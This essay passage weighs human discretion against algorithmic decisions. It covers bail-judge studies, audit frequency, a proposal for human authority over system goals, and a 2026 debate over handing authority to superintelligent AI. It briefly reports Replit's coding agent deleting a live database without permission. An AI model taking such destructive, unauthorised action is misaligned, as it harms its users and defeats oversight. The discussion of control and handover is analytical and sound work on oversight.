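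No one can list the exceptions to a rule in advance, which seems to be a reason for giving a person discretion over every case. But that discretion also lets the person depart from the rule when it is right. Crootof and colleagues warn that if people routinely tailor results, the institution loses both the accuracy of a good algorithm and the fairness of treating similar cases alike. Whether discretion helps therefore depends on how often people recognise a real exception. The best large-scale evidence on this comes from American bail decisions.

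### What bail judges add

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Researchers can check decisions to release by seeing whether the defendants return to court and avoid another arrest, but they can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had made judges' bail decisions, relying partly on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, they suggested that the algorithm did better because judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal.

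A simulation that replaces judges with an algorithm cannot show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who already had such advice and could override it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first places in the country to introduce a risk score for bail.

A judge might override the algorithm's risk score because she wants to release more people, which is a difference in values, or because she thinks the score is wrong about a particular defendant. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for instance, they asked how the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. They estimated how the defendants she had jailed would have behaved by using similar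 defendants who happened to come before more lenient judges.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

| | Judges who beat the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
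| How often and for whom they overrode it | Much the same | Much the same |
| What they gave more importance to, in a survey | Mental health, substance abuse, financial resources | Demographic factors such as race |
| Conditions they favoured for release | Treatment or counselling | Money bail |
| After another defendant's arrest for a violent crime | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk defendants |

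Human discretion made decisions more accurate in a few courtrooms but less accurate in most. The better judges seem to have learned relevant facts that were not in the algorithm's data. The other judges had access to the same kind of information but gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an address in another state.

A court could let only the judges with good records override the score. Those judges and the others overrode it at similar rates, so the court would need outcomes from many cases to tell them apart, and would still misjudge some of them. Defendants might also object that a judge's past results determined whether the judge could override the score in their case. Angelova and colleagues suggest a gentler approach: teaching judges which additional facts matter, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

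Other work supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This does not contradict the 90% figure, because the estimate is a minimum and covers only a particular kind of mistake.

Bail is also an unusually favourable test for an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues studied a city where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the algorithm has a single outcome to predict. Their results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests as misconduct. A sentencing judge also has to weigh blame, remorse and the interests of victims, and no later event shows whether the judge weighed them correctly.

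### Errors repeated at scale

If one model decides every claim, a single fault can affect all of them, as when Robodebt applied the same averaging method to hundreds of thousands of people. A thousand officials will make different mistakes, and one of them may notice something the others missed. On this argument, independent human judgment is worth some loss of accuracy in most years because it limits the damage a single fault can do.

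However, the variety in human decisions that provides the insurance is also unfair. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge decides differently from day to day. A defendant whom a harsh judge wrongly jails gains nothing when a lenient judge wrongly releases someone else.

The judgment also has to be independent. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave exactly the same record but only one involves an error, nobody who reads only the record can always tell them apart, however many people read it. They give the example of invented references, which appeared in about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026. A false reference can look exactly like a real one on the page, so a checker has to search the literature.

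The result applies to people as much as to software. An analyst who reads only the detector's score and the payment history may judge the case no better than a second detector would. Phoning the customer gives the analyst information that is not in the record.

The random audits described earlier can provide much of the same protection, because a fault that affects many cases will soon appear in them. Suppose an update makes the bank's software wrong in 5% of cases. If staff investigate 100 random cases a day without seeing the software's score, they have a 99.4% chance of including at least one error on the first day. Someone must then recognise the error and have the power to stop the software.

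### Human authority over purposes

*The Ineliminable Anchor*, published in October 2026, proposes a division of authority that leaves people much less to do in each case. An *anchor* is a point where outside information or a human-approved standard enters an automated system. Li and colleagues argue that people must authorise and revise the system's purposes, while software can do routine checking and carry out the work once someone has validated it.

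They want designers to settle three things in order: what information a check needs and whether the system's own record contains it, who checks and how often, and who may change the goal. For the frequency of checks, they offer a formula. If each step of a task is right with probability at least p when the earlier steps were right, then L steps in a row are all right with probability at least p^L. To keep this above a target t, the longest run between checks is

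L = ln t / ln p, rounded down.

With steps that are 95% reliable and a target of 50%, a check has to come at least every 13 steps.

The model does not show that frequent checks always reduce risk. In a 100-step example, Li and colleagues assume that each check repairs 99% of the faulty states it meets. The chance that at least one of eight spaced checks leaves an error is at most 3.8%, while the chance that a single check at the end leaves one is at most 1%. These figures measure different events, and a checker might find it much harder to repair a hundred steps at once than thirteen. The better reason to check early is that some steps can't be undone, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database without permission. The bank should likewise check before it returns a payment or closes an account.

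These results show that some judgments need information from outside the system, but not that a person has to supply it. Li and colleagues accept that sensors, data and other software can carry a human standard. The human role comes from their premise that the AI serves human purposes and that an authorised person or institution sets its goal. Someone who thinks a wiser AI should choose the goals would reject that premise. Li and colleagues treat who may revise the goal as a normative question, so their proofs cannot settle it.

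Accuracy alone does not justify letting a machine choose the goals, because accuracy is measured against goals that someone has already chosen. A bank cannot learn from more data about past frauds how many honest customers it may delay to stop one thief. An advanced AI might predict what the customers would choose if they thought about it carefully, perhaps better than the bank's board could. But correctly predicting that they would agree is different from asking them, especially if they cannot change the answer later.

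### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should keep the final decision. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

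Supporters of giving AI the final decision argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping human control becomes irrational or even unethical. For example, they say people should drive much less if the evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. Mills said he expects many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

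Rival executives objected to a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro's (2026) *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

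Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had called the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He told the audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a similar account from an employee of a large AI lab, who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other once superintelligence exists.

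Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should not trade away its legitimacy or self-determination to become safer or more efficient, and he drew a comparison with old arguments for autocracy, which he said speed could not justify either. He opposes letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei considers automating such tasks clearly desirable in many cases, though he would slow or stop some automation to limit job losses or to prevent AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision.

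Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

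The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, since both say people should govern and both sell products that automate more and more work. It remains unclear where a task ends and governing begins. Deciding benefit claims is a task that software can complete, but it is also an exercise of public power over people who cannot take their claims elsewhere. None of Amodei's three examples involves that kind of power. Wang and Altman's statements also leave the boundary unclear, because a ban on handing over "society" could still allow an agency to automate every claim decision.

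People could also hand over control by automating many separate tasks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people largely because they needed people to take part. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to look after its citizens. Each decision to automate could be sensible by itself, and auditors checking any one system would find nothing wrong.

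Preserving people's political power may be the most serious reason to accept some loss of accuracy, but it is a poor guide to which decisions people should keep. Paying people to judge statements, when they make 34 more mistakes per 1,000 than the machine, would do little to preserve that power. Keeping human control over laws, budgets and the ability to shut systems down would probably do more, if enough people still understood the systems well enough to exercise that control.

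In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that the public has not even voted on whether AI companies should build machines to replace people, and argues that voters would reject the project if asked. He directs this criticism at Amodei, but it applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are racing to build the same technology.
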